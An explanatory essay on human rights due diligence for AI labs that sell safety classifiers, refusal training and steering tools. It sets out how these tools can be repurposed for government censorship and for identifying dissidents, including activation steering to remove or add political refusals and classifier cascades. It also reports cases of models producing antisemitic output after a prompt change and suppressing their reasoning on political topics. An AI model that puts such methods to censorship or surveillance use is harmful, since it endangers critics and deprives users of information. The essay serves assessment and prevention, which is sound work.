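# Human rights due diligence for AI labs that supply safety and moderation tools

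## What is human rights due diligence, and what are AI safety tools?

Human rights due diligence is a company's ongoing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harm to people's rights that is connected with its business. Mining firms, clothing brands and telephone companies practised it before AI labs had much reason to. These labs, which train large AI models, have a reason now because they supply safety tools that limit what a model or its users may say. A tool that lets a social network take down threats can also help a government take down criticism or find the people who wrote it.

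Suppose a ministry of communications asks a lab for a classifier, a model that labels text against a written policy, to detect "harmful content" on the country's social networks. The ministry's policy follows national law, which treats insulting the head of state as harmful, along with child abuse material and incitement to violence. A classifier built to that policy would flag both jokes about the president and death threats, and the ministry would have a list of the accounts that posted either. The order is lawful in the customer's country, so the lab needs a standard other than local law to judge it by.

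### The standard for companies

Most of that standard comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles have three parts. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, by making laws and by investigating, punishing and redressing breaches. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding infringing them and dealing with any harm they are involved in. People who suffer abuse need access to remedy through courts or other channels that the state must provide, and a company that caused or contributed to the harm should help put it right.

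In the ministry's case, the state that ought to protect people's speech is threatening it. Under the United Nations' approach, a company's responsibility holds whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. Remedy is also difficult, since a blogger whom the classifier exposes would have to seek redress in the courts of the government that ordered it. Protection therefore depends mostly on preventing harm before the sale.

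The responsibility also covers a company's business relationships, expressly including those with state bodies such as ministries. What is expected of the company depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a customer. Due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new relationship, because the terms of the contract can raise or lower the risk. It should continue throughout the relationship, with new assessments before major decisions and when conditions in the country change, since an order that seemed harmless in a quiet year may not seem so before an election. The company should consult the people its product may affect or, if it cannot reach them safely, independent experts and human rights defenders.

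The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adapted this process to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. All its member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the text, according to *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's policy blog. It has six steps:

1. **Embed** responsible conduct in policies and management systems: senior managers adopt commitments and give particular staff the job of carrying them out.
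2. **Identify and assess** actual and potential harm: the company looks for the places where its products and customers could hurt people, and studies the worst in depth.
3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate**: it stops its own harmful conduct and presses its customers and suppliers to stop theirs.
4. **Track** implementation and results: it checks whether those measures worked.
5. **Communicate**: it tells the public and the people affected what it found and did.
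6. **Remediate** where appropriate: it helps to restore people to the position they would have been in without the harm.

The steps run at the same time and repeat, so a complaint found during tracking sends the company back to assessment. The United Nations used the term "due diligence" only for the middle four steps, and listed the policy commitment and the remedy process as separate requirements. The difference matters little in practice, because both bodies expect all six.

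In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a civil society network that had lobbied for a stronger text, is disappointed that the final version fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately left the choice of risks open so that the text would not become outdated. But the omission matters for an order like the ministry's, because the guidance's examples of high-risk uses include police surveillance and border control but not censorship. A lab has to find that risk in a passage on conflicting laws, where the OECD warns companies against contributing to the unjust criminalisation of human rights defenders and the repression of peaceful protest.

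Both standards are voluntary, in the sense that courts cannot enforce either document. The United Nations disclaimed any intention to create new obligations in international law, and the OECD describes its own standards as voluntary principles, though it notes that governments increasingly write due diligence into legislation. Companies are still not free to choose which parts to follow. The United Nations expects every company, whatever its size, to respect human rights, and does not let good works in one place offset a failure in another. For example, a lab that gives newsrooms free access to its models cannot use that to offset a failure in how it handles the ministry's order.

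In both documents, risk means risk to people. The United Nations allows a company to include human rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management, provided that the process covers more than risks to the company itself. The OECD calls this an "outward-facing" approach. An ordinary commercial review of the ministry's order would examine whether the ministry pays its bills, whether sanctions apply and whether the press might find out. A human rights review would examine what happens to the person whose post the classifier flags. A confidential contract with a solvent ministry may carry very little risk for the lab but a great deal for the president's critics.

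### Severity

A lab with thousands of customers cannot examine them all at once, so it needs to prioritize them by severity, which has three components. *Scale* is how grave the harm is. *Scope* is how far it reaches, such as how many people it affects. *Irremediability* is any limit on the ability to restore those people to their situation before the harm. The OECD illustrates scale with an AI system that tracks a target group's movements and daily habits to help someone act against the group. It illustrates scope with a biased welfare system that deprives thousands of families of financial aid.

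The ministry's classifier could score high on all three. Prison for a joke is a grave harm. A tool that scans every post on a national network affects millions of people. Quashing a conviction does not give back the time served, and once the police know who runs an anonymous account, its owner cannot become anonymous to them again.

When a company cannot address every harm at once, the United Nations tells it to start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to repair. The value of the contract does not affect this order, because revenue measures what the lab gains from a customer, not what a third person stands to lose. A pilot project for a ministry may bring in less than one retailer's shopping assistant, so a lab that based its scrutiny on revenue would review the retailer carefully and give the ministry a standard form.

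Commercial importance does matter later, when a company decides whether to leave a harmful relationship. The United Nations recognises that some relationships are "crucial" because they provide something essential to the business for which no reasonable alternative exists. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company must see change before it decides whether to leave. For as long as it stays, it should be able to show its continuing efforts to reduce the harm, and it must accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. A small company can use simpler procedures, but its measures must still match the severity of the impacts. This is relevant to AI because a start-up with a few dozen employees could supply a classifier for a whole country.

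The two standards differ slightly in how they treat likelihood. The United Nations ranks harms by severity alone, while the OECD ranks them by both severity and likelihood. The OECD expects a company facing one rare but severe risk and one common but milder risk to monitor both. The difference hardly matters for the ministry's order, because the customer has written the harmful use into the specification.

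### When may a state restrict speech?

A government may have a lawful reason to ask for a content classifier. International law allows states to restrict some speech and requires them to prohibit a little of it. Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, sets the test for whether a restriction is lawful. The Covenant binds only states, but it is among the instruments that define the rights companies should respect, so a lab can use the same test to assess the restrictions a government is asking it to help enforce.

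*General comment No. 34* (2011), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains the test in detail. A restriction must satisfy all four conditions.

*Legality* requires a public law that is precise enough for people to know what they may say and does not let officials restrict whatever they choose. *Legitimate aim* limits the state to a closed list of purposes: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. *Necessity* means that the state could not achieve its aim without restricting speech. The UN Human Rights Committee gives the example of a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, which fails this test if measures that do not restrict speech would protect them just as well. The Committee had accepted that it was necessary to move a teacher who had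 published material hostile to a religious community to a post outside the classroom, to protect children of that faith in the school district. *Proportionality* requires the least intrusive measure that would work, and the restriction on speech must be in proportion to the interest it protects. This test applies to how officials enforce a law as well as to its wording.

The state bears the burden of proof. It must show the precise nature of the threat and a direct and immediate connection between the threat and the speech it wants to restrict.

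Suppose that, after a series of attacks on an ethnic minority, a government asks for a classifier to find posts that call for violence against that minority. This request could pass the Article 19(3) test. A published statute defines the offence narrowly, human reviewers check each flagged post, and its author can appeal to a court. The aim is to protect the rights of others and public order. The attacks show a specific threat, the posts call directly for more attacks, and slower measures such as public education would come too late. The measure does not restrict other speech about the minority, including offensive speech. Article 20 of the Covenant obliges states to ban national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Such bans must still meet the Article 19(3) test, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its summary of the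 general comment. If the classifier flagged every post that named the minority, it would restrict far more speech than the statute does, and the scheme would fail on proportionality.

The ministry's original order fails the legality test because "harmful content" is too vague on its own, although a carefully drafted insult law might pass. The ministry would then probably name protecting the president's reputation as its aim. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that public figures have rights too, but it holds that merely insulting them does not justify a penalty, that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, and that laws against lese majesty (insulting a ruler) are a cause for concern. The order also fails the necessity test, because a joke poses no specific threat, and the proportionality test, because the Covenant places a particularly high value on open debate about political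 figures. The policy's other categories, child abuse material and incitement, could well pass by themselves, so a lab has to judge such an order category by category.

Local law may still require what the Covenant forbids. The United Nations asks companies to obey applicable law, to honour international rights as far as circumstances permit, and to be able to show that they tried. The OECD says a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law, but it also suggests that companies stay out of, or leave, places where they cannot respect human rights. The conflict is sharpest for a company with staff and equipment in the country. A lab that sells from abroad can usually decline the order without breaking any law there.

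### The tools and how they reach customers

Safety tools, as the term applies here, are four techniques that developers built mainly to keep models from doing harm.

- **Refusal** is a model's declining to answer a request. Developers usually train the behaviour into the model, but instructions or an added filter can also produce it.
- A **safety classifier** labels text or images against a written policy, so that an operator can block, flag or log them. This is what the ministry ordered.
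- A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's conversation begins. Users generally do not see it.
- **Activation steering** changes a model's behaviour while it runs, by adding a chosen direction to its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. It requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

The OECD lists content filters and pre-set safe answers among the measures a company can take to reduce harm when it deploys generative AI. For a lab that sells them, these tools are also products. Whether they protect anyone depends on the policy the customer applies, so calling them safety tools does not justify leaving them out of the assessment.

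Several companies may contribute to one AI system. BSR, a non-profit consultancy whose members include many large technology companies, describes this value chain in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). The chain runs from data suppliers to developers of general-purpose models, developers who build on those models, businesses that deploy the resulting systems, and individuals who use them. One company can fill several of these roles. Stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech may require changing the application's filter, training the model further and cleaning the data, with a different company responsible for each. A government ministry could also use the same components to build a censorship system.

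BSR also cautions that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot tailor its precautions to particular uses, because those uses have not been decided yet. This reasonably limits what to expect of a lab that sells general access to a model, but it does little to excuse a lab that has already received a ministry's written policy.

The tools reach customers by four main routes, and these can combine:

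| Route | What the customer gets | What the lab can know at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Access over the internet to a model that the lab runs | The account holder and the stated purpose |
| Custom fine-tuning | A model that the lab trains further on the customer's own examples | The customer, and the examples of what it wants flagged or refused |
| Reseller or cloud platform | Access through another company, often inside a larger product | The intermediary, but perhaps not the end user |
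| Open weights | Model parameters that anyone may download, run and alter | Very little about any individual user |

The OECD describes a similar range of access, from fully closed systems to fully downloadable ones, and notes that licence terms become hard to enforce when systems are openly available. It expects companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A lab that publishes open weights has to do this before release, because a ministry can then download a classifier and load its own policy without placing an order that the lab could review.

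## How can tools built for safety be used for censorship and surveillance?

Every safety tool enforces someone's decision about what a model or its users may say. Changing the target from bomb-making instructions to criticism of the president changes who the tool harms, but it may change very little of the engineering, depending on the technique. A ministry's staff can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while removing a country's political history from a model's training data means training a new model.

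### Methods that are indifferent to purpose

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that alignment methods are dual-use, like nuclear physics, and that better safeguards also give censors better tools. They start from a common definition of AI alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which does not specify whose. A method that satisfies this definition will fit a model to the values of whoever controls the training, so the same technique can make a model withhold a bomb recipe or the history of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann do not want the research to stop, because models without safeguards also do serious harm.

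All alignment suppresses or alters some output, so the argument needs a test for misuse. Ball and Hackemann propose two. A use is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. The human rights test relies on the conditions of Article 19. The private-interest test is broader because it would also cover a company owner who tilts a chatbot towards their own opinions without government involvement.

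The argument holds better for methods than for finished products. A classifier that a lab has trained only on images of child abuse cannot find jokes about the president, and someone would have to train it again on jokes. A classifier that applies whatever policy its operator types in needs no such work. For a lab assessing an order, the useful measure is therefore the amount of work between the tool as delivered and its repressive version. Ball and Hackemann's comparison of three groups of methods comes close to measuring this:

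| | Filtering training data | Training after the base model exists | Control at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Keyword lists, quality classifiers | Refusal training, written guidelines | System prompts, safety classifiers |
| Access needed | The whole training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
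| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Methods that take few resources change the model least. Activation steering falls between the last two columns because it acts at run time but requires access to the model's weights.

### Filtering training data

Before training a language model, developers clean the large body of text it will learn from. They use simple rules, such as dropping web pages that contain too many obscene words, and trained classifiers that score pages for quality. A censor could add political terms to the word list, add opposition newspapers to a list of blocked sites, or train the classifier to reject a point of view. Keywords can remove a particular event, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier. In either case the censor must pay to train a model from scratch, which limits the method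 to large developers and the states that can direct them. The advantage for the censor is that the model cannot repeat the removed information unless someone supplies it later.

China has written this kind of filtering into a technical standard. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, required developers to remove "illegal and unhealthy information" using keywords, classification models and manual sampling. Developers had to blacklist any source in which such information made up more than 5% of the content. The draft listed 31 risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and personal data leaks, would appear on a safety list in any country, while others concerned China's political system and history. The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title, *anquan*, can also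 mean "security".

The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 5% threshold and the 31 categories, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, and specifies a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The standard is formally recommended rather than mandatory.

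A state that shapes the text on the public internet can also influence models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Fortune (2026) described a study in which several Western models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. To test the effect of such text, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model whose training data contained almost none of it, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. A small team could collect 6,400 articles, so adding slanted text appears to take far less effort than filtering out everything else.

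Filtering also misses a lot of material. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied a model from the Chinese Qwen family that refused most questions about sensitive Chinese politics but still held substantial knowledge of those subjects, including opposing views. They concluded that developers can hardly remove a topic completely from datasets this large, which would explain why a censor also needs the other tools.

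### Refusal training and written guidelines

Developers train a base model further to make it helpful and have it refuse some requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and they then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. A censor can use this method by choosing the people who compare the answers and instructing them on what to prefer. If they always prefer a polite refusal to an account of a protest, the model learns to refuse such requests.

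Other methods replace much of this human labour with a document. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles, and the resulting preferences are used in training. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann point out that these methods make it easier to realign a model, because a developer can edit the guidelines without gathering new preferences. The developer still needs the weights, skilled staff and a fair amount of computing power. The resulting behaviour persists across conversations, though further training or cleverly worded prompts can undo it.

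The best-known government demands of this kind come from China. The country's internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives safe answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Davies's *Communist AI?* (2024) relays a Financial Times report that officials were testing models from start-ups and from large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* summarises another Journal account, which describes a test of 2,000 frequently updated questions, with a refusal rate of 95% on forbidden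 subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

The figures come from journalists' sources and differ, perhaps because they describe different stages of the process. The regulator's 2023 draft standard supports the general picture, since it also required a bank of questions for testing refusals.

The regulator does not seem to want a model that refuses all political questions, though one would be easy to build. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported that a chatbot must refuse fewer than 5% of questions during testing, so that it cannot avoid political subjects altogether. The model has to refuse what is forbidden and give acceptable answers to the rest. A lab that looks only for refusals will therefore miss part of the censorship.

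In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found both kinds of behaviour in models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave three such models 513 harmful requests and 1,455 questions likely to offend the Chinese government. The largest model refused about 44% of the political questions and 26% of the harmful requests, and the two smaller ones also refused political questions more often. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of the political questions, compared with at most about 5% of the harmful requests. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". Many of the answers that followed contained no refusal but kept close to the government's position.

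Cyberey and Evans counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the rates are approximate, but the order of the topics matters more. The models refused political requests more often than requests about crime, which suggests that the political refusals were not a side effect of general caution.

### System prompts

Anyone who has permission to configure the service and can write clear instructions can rewrite a system prompt. This requires no training of the model, and the change takes effect immediately. A ministry that runs a public information chatbot could tell the model to decline questions about an opposition party, or to answer them only from the state news agency. It could also restore the original instructions before an inspection and put the new ones back afterwards.

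Controlling a model through its system prompt is crude, because a few words can have effects far beyond the subject the operator had in mind. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his AI company's chatbot, and Ball and Hackemann cite reports that changes to its system prompt apparently caused the shift that followed. One new instruction encouraged the model to be politically incorrect, and Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Changing the prompt also leaves the underlying model's knowledge intact, so a persistent user may still get an answer the operator wanted to block.

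### Classifiers and customer-written policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of texts that staff have labeled safe or unsafe according to a policy. The classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from the labels. A customer who wants a different policy must collect and label new examples, then train the classifier again. A ministry with a new list of forbidden subjects would therefore need weeks of work and probably the help of a supplier, who would see the examples.

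OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, let the operator write the moderation policy, which the lab need never see. The operator supplies the policy and the content to judge, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI gives harmless examples, such as a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating or a review site looking for fake reviews, but the policy can cover any subject. An official could paste in the country's insult law, test the results on a few hundred posts, and reword the policy wherever the model failed to flag a joke.

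A government ministry can easily obtain OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have open weights and a permissive licence. The larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single H100, a data-centre processor, according to its model card, and there is a smaller version. Customers run both on their own infrastructure. OpenAI does not offer them through its hosted services, so it has no logs in which it could notice a ministry's policy.

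Moderating with a reasoning model has two limits, which would also affect a censor. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing. OpenAI addresses the second limit in its own products by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the content they flag to a slower reasoning model, and a national censor could do the same.

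At least one Chinese system appears to use a language model for censorship. A leaked database contained 133,000 examples for a model meant to flag anything the government considers sensitive, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police officers who were extorting entrepreneurs. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) put the dataset at 300 gigabytes and described 38 categories, including ordinary ones such as culture and sports. Nobody has established who built it. A list of banned words would not reliably catch a complaint about poverty, so a censor needs a tool that can recognise a grievance in unfamiliar words. A moderator needs the same ability to recognise a veiled threat.

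Classifiers can censor a chatbot's answers too. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues note in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that refusal training is not necessarily reliable enough for strict information control, and that services such as WeChat have spent years developing separate blocking techniques. Users can sometimes see the blocking happen. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a study of Chinese chatbots, describes DeepSeek deleting its own reply in front of the user. In one such case, the model had evidently produced an answer before something outside it intervened. These layers also miss some content. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in a recent three-month period.

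### Activation steering

In its simplest form, the change that steering makes to a model's activations is

h' = h + αv

where *h* is the list of activations at some layer of the model, *v* is a direction associated with a behaviour, and α sets the strength. Researchers estimate *v* by comparing the activations for prompts that the model refuses with those for prompts that it answers. If *v* points towards refusal, a positive α makes refusal more likely and a negative α makes it less likely. Besides the weights, the operator needs some knowledge of machine learning. A customer who only has access to a hosted model cannot steer it unless the lab offers this as a feature.

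Cyberey and Evans showed that the same direction can be used to reduce or increase refusals. A negative α reduced refusals in all eight of the general-purpose models they tried. When α was positive, some models refused nearly everything. For Google's small Gemma model, the chance of refusing a harmless instruction rose from 1% to almost 100%. Such indiscriminate refusal would be of little use to a government that wants a chatbot to avoid politics but otherwise work normally.

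García-Ferrero and colleagues came closer to removing political refusals while keeping safety refusals. Their main test model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen system, refused 92.35% of 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Steering reduced that to 23.82%, and the model still refused 99% of a separate set of harmful requests. Some of the remaining political refusals may have been justified, since a few of the questions could be read as incitement to insurrection. Steering also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from about 77% to 68%. In two much smaller models, it reduced refusals of harmful requests as well, to 78% and 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, so steering cannot remove one kind alone.

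They then reversed the direction and tested the large model on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. Without steering, the model refused 25% of these questions. Steering raised the rate to nearly 50% with little effect on other subjects, and to as much as 72% with a modest increase in refusals elsewhere. When they pushed for 100%, the model refused most ordinary requests too. A government could therefore currently use steering to make a chatbot avoid many political questions, but would need another method to make it refuse them all and still be useful for other requests.

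Both teams studied political refusals mainly to remove them, which can widen access to information. A dissident could steer a downloaded model to discuss subjects that its developer had suppressed. But Cyberey and Evans state that their method does not depend on the purpose of the censorship. They give the hypothetical example of a company that steers a model towards refusal for children and towards compliance for business customers. A state-controlled service could use the same method to steer a model towards refusal for people in a restive province.

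### Blocking a message and finding its author

A classifier labels a piece of text but doesn't identify who wrote it. The operator can find that in other records, such as the account, the telephone number behind it and the internet address. Once the operator stores the label next to the account number, a simple database search can produce a list of people whose text was given that label. Blocking text interferes with the right to speak and to receive information. Identifying the writer also invades privacy and can lead to arrest.

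Data filtering, refusal training, system prompts and steering shape what a model tells its users without needing a record of who asked, but a government can require one by regulation. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Language Log, Chinese operators must stop serving any user who asks improper questions three times in a row, or five times in one day. To apply that rule, a company has to count each user's improper questions, so refusing to give an answer the government doesn't want also creates evidence about the person who asked.

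How much a classifier's mistakes matter also depends on whether a government uses it to delete messages or to identify people. Suppose a national network carries 100 million messages in a day, 10,000 of which express dissent. The government's classifier flags 95% of the dissenting messages (its recall) and 1% of all the others (its false-positive rate).

- Dissenting messages flagged: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
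- Other messages flagged: 1% of 99,990,000 = 999,900
- Share of flags that are right: 9,500 ÷ 1,009,400 = 0.94%

More than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the classifier sounds accurate. Dissent is so rare that the classifier's false flags, at 1% of everything else, vastly outnumber its correct ones.

This level of accuracy may be good enough for deletion. A censor who removes every flagged message eliminates 95% of the dissent and 1% of the remaining traffic. A commercial platform would worry about annoying almost a million customers a day, but a government that answers to nobody can tolerate these mistakes. Some of the people whose harmless messages disappear will probably also become more careful about what they write.

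The software would barely help police identify the government's opponents. If every flagged message came from a different person, the resulting list would contain about 105 bystanders for each critic, and officers who investigated 1,000 people at random from it would find nine or ten critics. The list would still be dangerous, because an officer who trusts the software may treat all 1,000 as suspects.

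Better screening changes that quickly. The police could pass every flagged message to a second, slower classifier, much as OpenAI does for its own moderation, or they could buy a much more precise one:

| Screening | Dissenting messages flagged | Other messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 1% false positives | 9,500 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 9,025 | 9,999 | 47% |
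| One classifier, 0.001% false positives | 9,500 | about 1,000 | 90% |

The second row assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may well misclassify the same sarcasm. But the police can shorten the list further by ranking accounts by number of flags. Someone who sends 100 ordinary messages will get one false flag on average, while someone who sends ten critical ones will get nine or ten correct flags.

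With the most precise classifier, the police have some 10,500 names, nine in ten of them correct. This is better for hundreds of thousands of bystanders but much worse for the critics. Ball and Hackemann point out more generally that more precise classifiers also make censorship more effective. Accuracy is therefore a safeguard only when the policy being enforced is legitimate. Reducing errors in a classifier for incitement to violence protects people who have incited nobody, but if the policy forbids criticism of the president, a lab that reduces errors is helping the police find the critics.

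### Surveillance tools in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI bans accounts that break its rules and publishes reports on some of them. These reports are a rare source of evidence about how people who appear to work for a government use AI to watch its critics. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. According to that material, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram and looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

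One operator asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often referenced Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B as the model for the analysis. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had deployed the tool. The company banned the accounts under its rule against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals, according to an Axios article in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) adds several cases. One user asked ChatGPT for project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social networks for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, were travelling. The proposal did not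 define "high-risk". Other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers.

The fullest account is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. In the reports, the user claimed that one province alone had 300 operators and described using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly through open-weight models run on local machines, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but did not say that AI had identified her. OpenAI matched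 some of the claims about online harassment to real posts, but could not confirm the claims about local models.

OpenAI has since concentrated on propaganda. Its reports of June and August 2026 covered influence operations from China and Russia. The newest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers Russian and Iranian campaigns that used fake journalists and a think tank.

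These cases are limited evidence. OpenAI sees only its own service, and it described the October 2025 cases as a limited snapshot of individual users, not of institutions adopting its models. Much of what the users wrote was salesmanship or reporting to superiors, both of which encourage exaggeration. The models they named are general-purpose, so the cases do not show a government running a classifier that a lab had released for safety. They do show demand for tools that can read large numbers of posts, pick out the political ones and trace the people behind them, which are the same functions. They also show that a ban may achieve little, because OpenAI could stop these users from polishing their proposals and debugging their code with its models, but not from running Llama or Qwen on their own computers.

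### Could governments censor without these tools?

Governments censored for centuries without AI, and they can still jail editors, block websites or ban a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that states have other means of censorship, and give China's exclusion of Western models as an example. They also consider the protection that constitutions and courts in liberal democracies offer against government abuse of AI. They argue that this protection requires a strong rule of law and officials who are able and willing to enforce it, both of which are missing in the countries most likely to misuse these tools.

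AI safety tools can do harm even where governments already have other means of censorship and surveillance. Banning a service is visible to everyone and deprives the country of its benefits. Semafor reported that some Chinese officials hesitate to regulate AI too heavily because they fear ending up with second-rate technology. Selective refusal avoids this trade-off because it changes only the political answers, so engineers and students keep a capable assistant. Classifiers also reduce the labour that censorship requires. According to Global Voices, some analysts see the leaked Chinese dataset as a sign that AI is replacing a system that needed thousands of human censors. Governments that could never have hired that many people may be able to afford the few processors a classifier needs.

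A lab's refusal to supply a censorship tool is more likely to protect the government's critics when the order comes from a small ministry with few engineers. The ministry can download an open-weight model instead, but someone still has to collect examples in the local language, tune the classifier, connect it to the network's traffic and keep it working as people invent new ways to avoid it. A lab that does this work under contract may be supplying something the ministry could not have obtained elsewhere. One lab's refusal makes little difference in China, which has strong developers of its own and the power to direct them.

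## When does a lab share responsibility for what a customer does?

A lab that helps a government censor may share responsibility for the result, even if the government could have censored without it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the lab's responsibility depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. This distinction determines whether the lab owes a remedy to a blogger whom its classifier exposed, or need only press the government to change its conduct. Legal liability is a separate question of national law.

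### Three degrees of involvement

A company causes a harm when its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about. It contributes when it does harm alongside others, or when it enables or encourages someone else to do harm. It is directly linked when it neither causes nor contributes to a harm, but a business partner's harm involves the company's operations, products or services. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to interpreting the principles, gives examples of each. A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race causes harm. An internet company may be contributing if it gives user data to a government that then traces and prosecutes dissidents. When clinics use medical scans to identify female foetuses for abortion, the supplier of the scans may be only directly linked.

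| Involvement | What the company should do | Does it owe remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contribute | Stop its own part, and use leverage to reduce the rest | Yes, for its share |
| Directly linked | Use leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails | No, though it may choose to help |

Ruggie (2017), who drafted the UN Guiding Principles, explained in a letter to the OECD that he put "directly" before "linked" to exclude the argument that a chief executive's friendship with a minister connects the company to every abuse the government commits. The harm has to involve something the company makes or does. A lab that sells a translation tool to a health ministry is not linked to arrests by the same government's police unless the police use the tool.

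In 2017, the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) told BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, that there is no formula for dividing up remedy. Each company's share depends on the case, and the client always keeps its own responsibility. If a bank paid for everything, the other companies involved would have a reason to deny their part. A lab cannot release a jailed blogger, but remedy can also include an apology, compensation and measures to prevent the harm from happening again.

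### How much help is a contribution?

Under the OECD's standard, a company contributes to a harm only if its contribution is substantial, which excludes minor or trivial help. For example, a lab does not contribute to censorship because a censorship bureau writes its memos in the lab's text editor. The UN Guiding Principles set no such threshold, but OHCHR thinks this makes little difference in practice. A company must have made the harm more likely to have contributed to it, and trivial help does not make harm more likely.

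"Substantial" describes the company's part in the harm, not how badly the victims suffer. Ruggie objected when a draft of the OECD's earlier general guidance used "significant" to decide whether a company had contributed, because severity affects what a company should do about a harm, not whether it is involved. A lab that tunes a classifier to find one journalist's anonymous posts has made a substantial contribution, even if only one person goes to prison.

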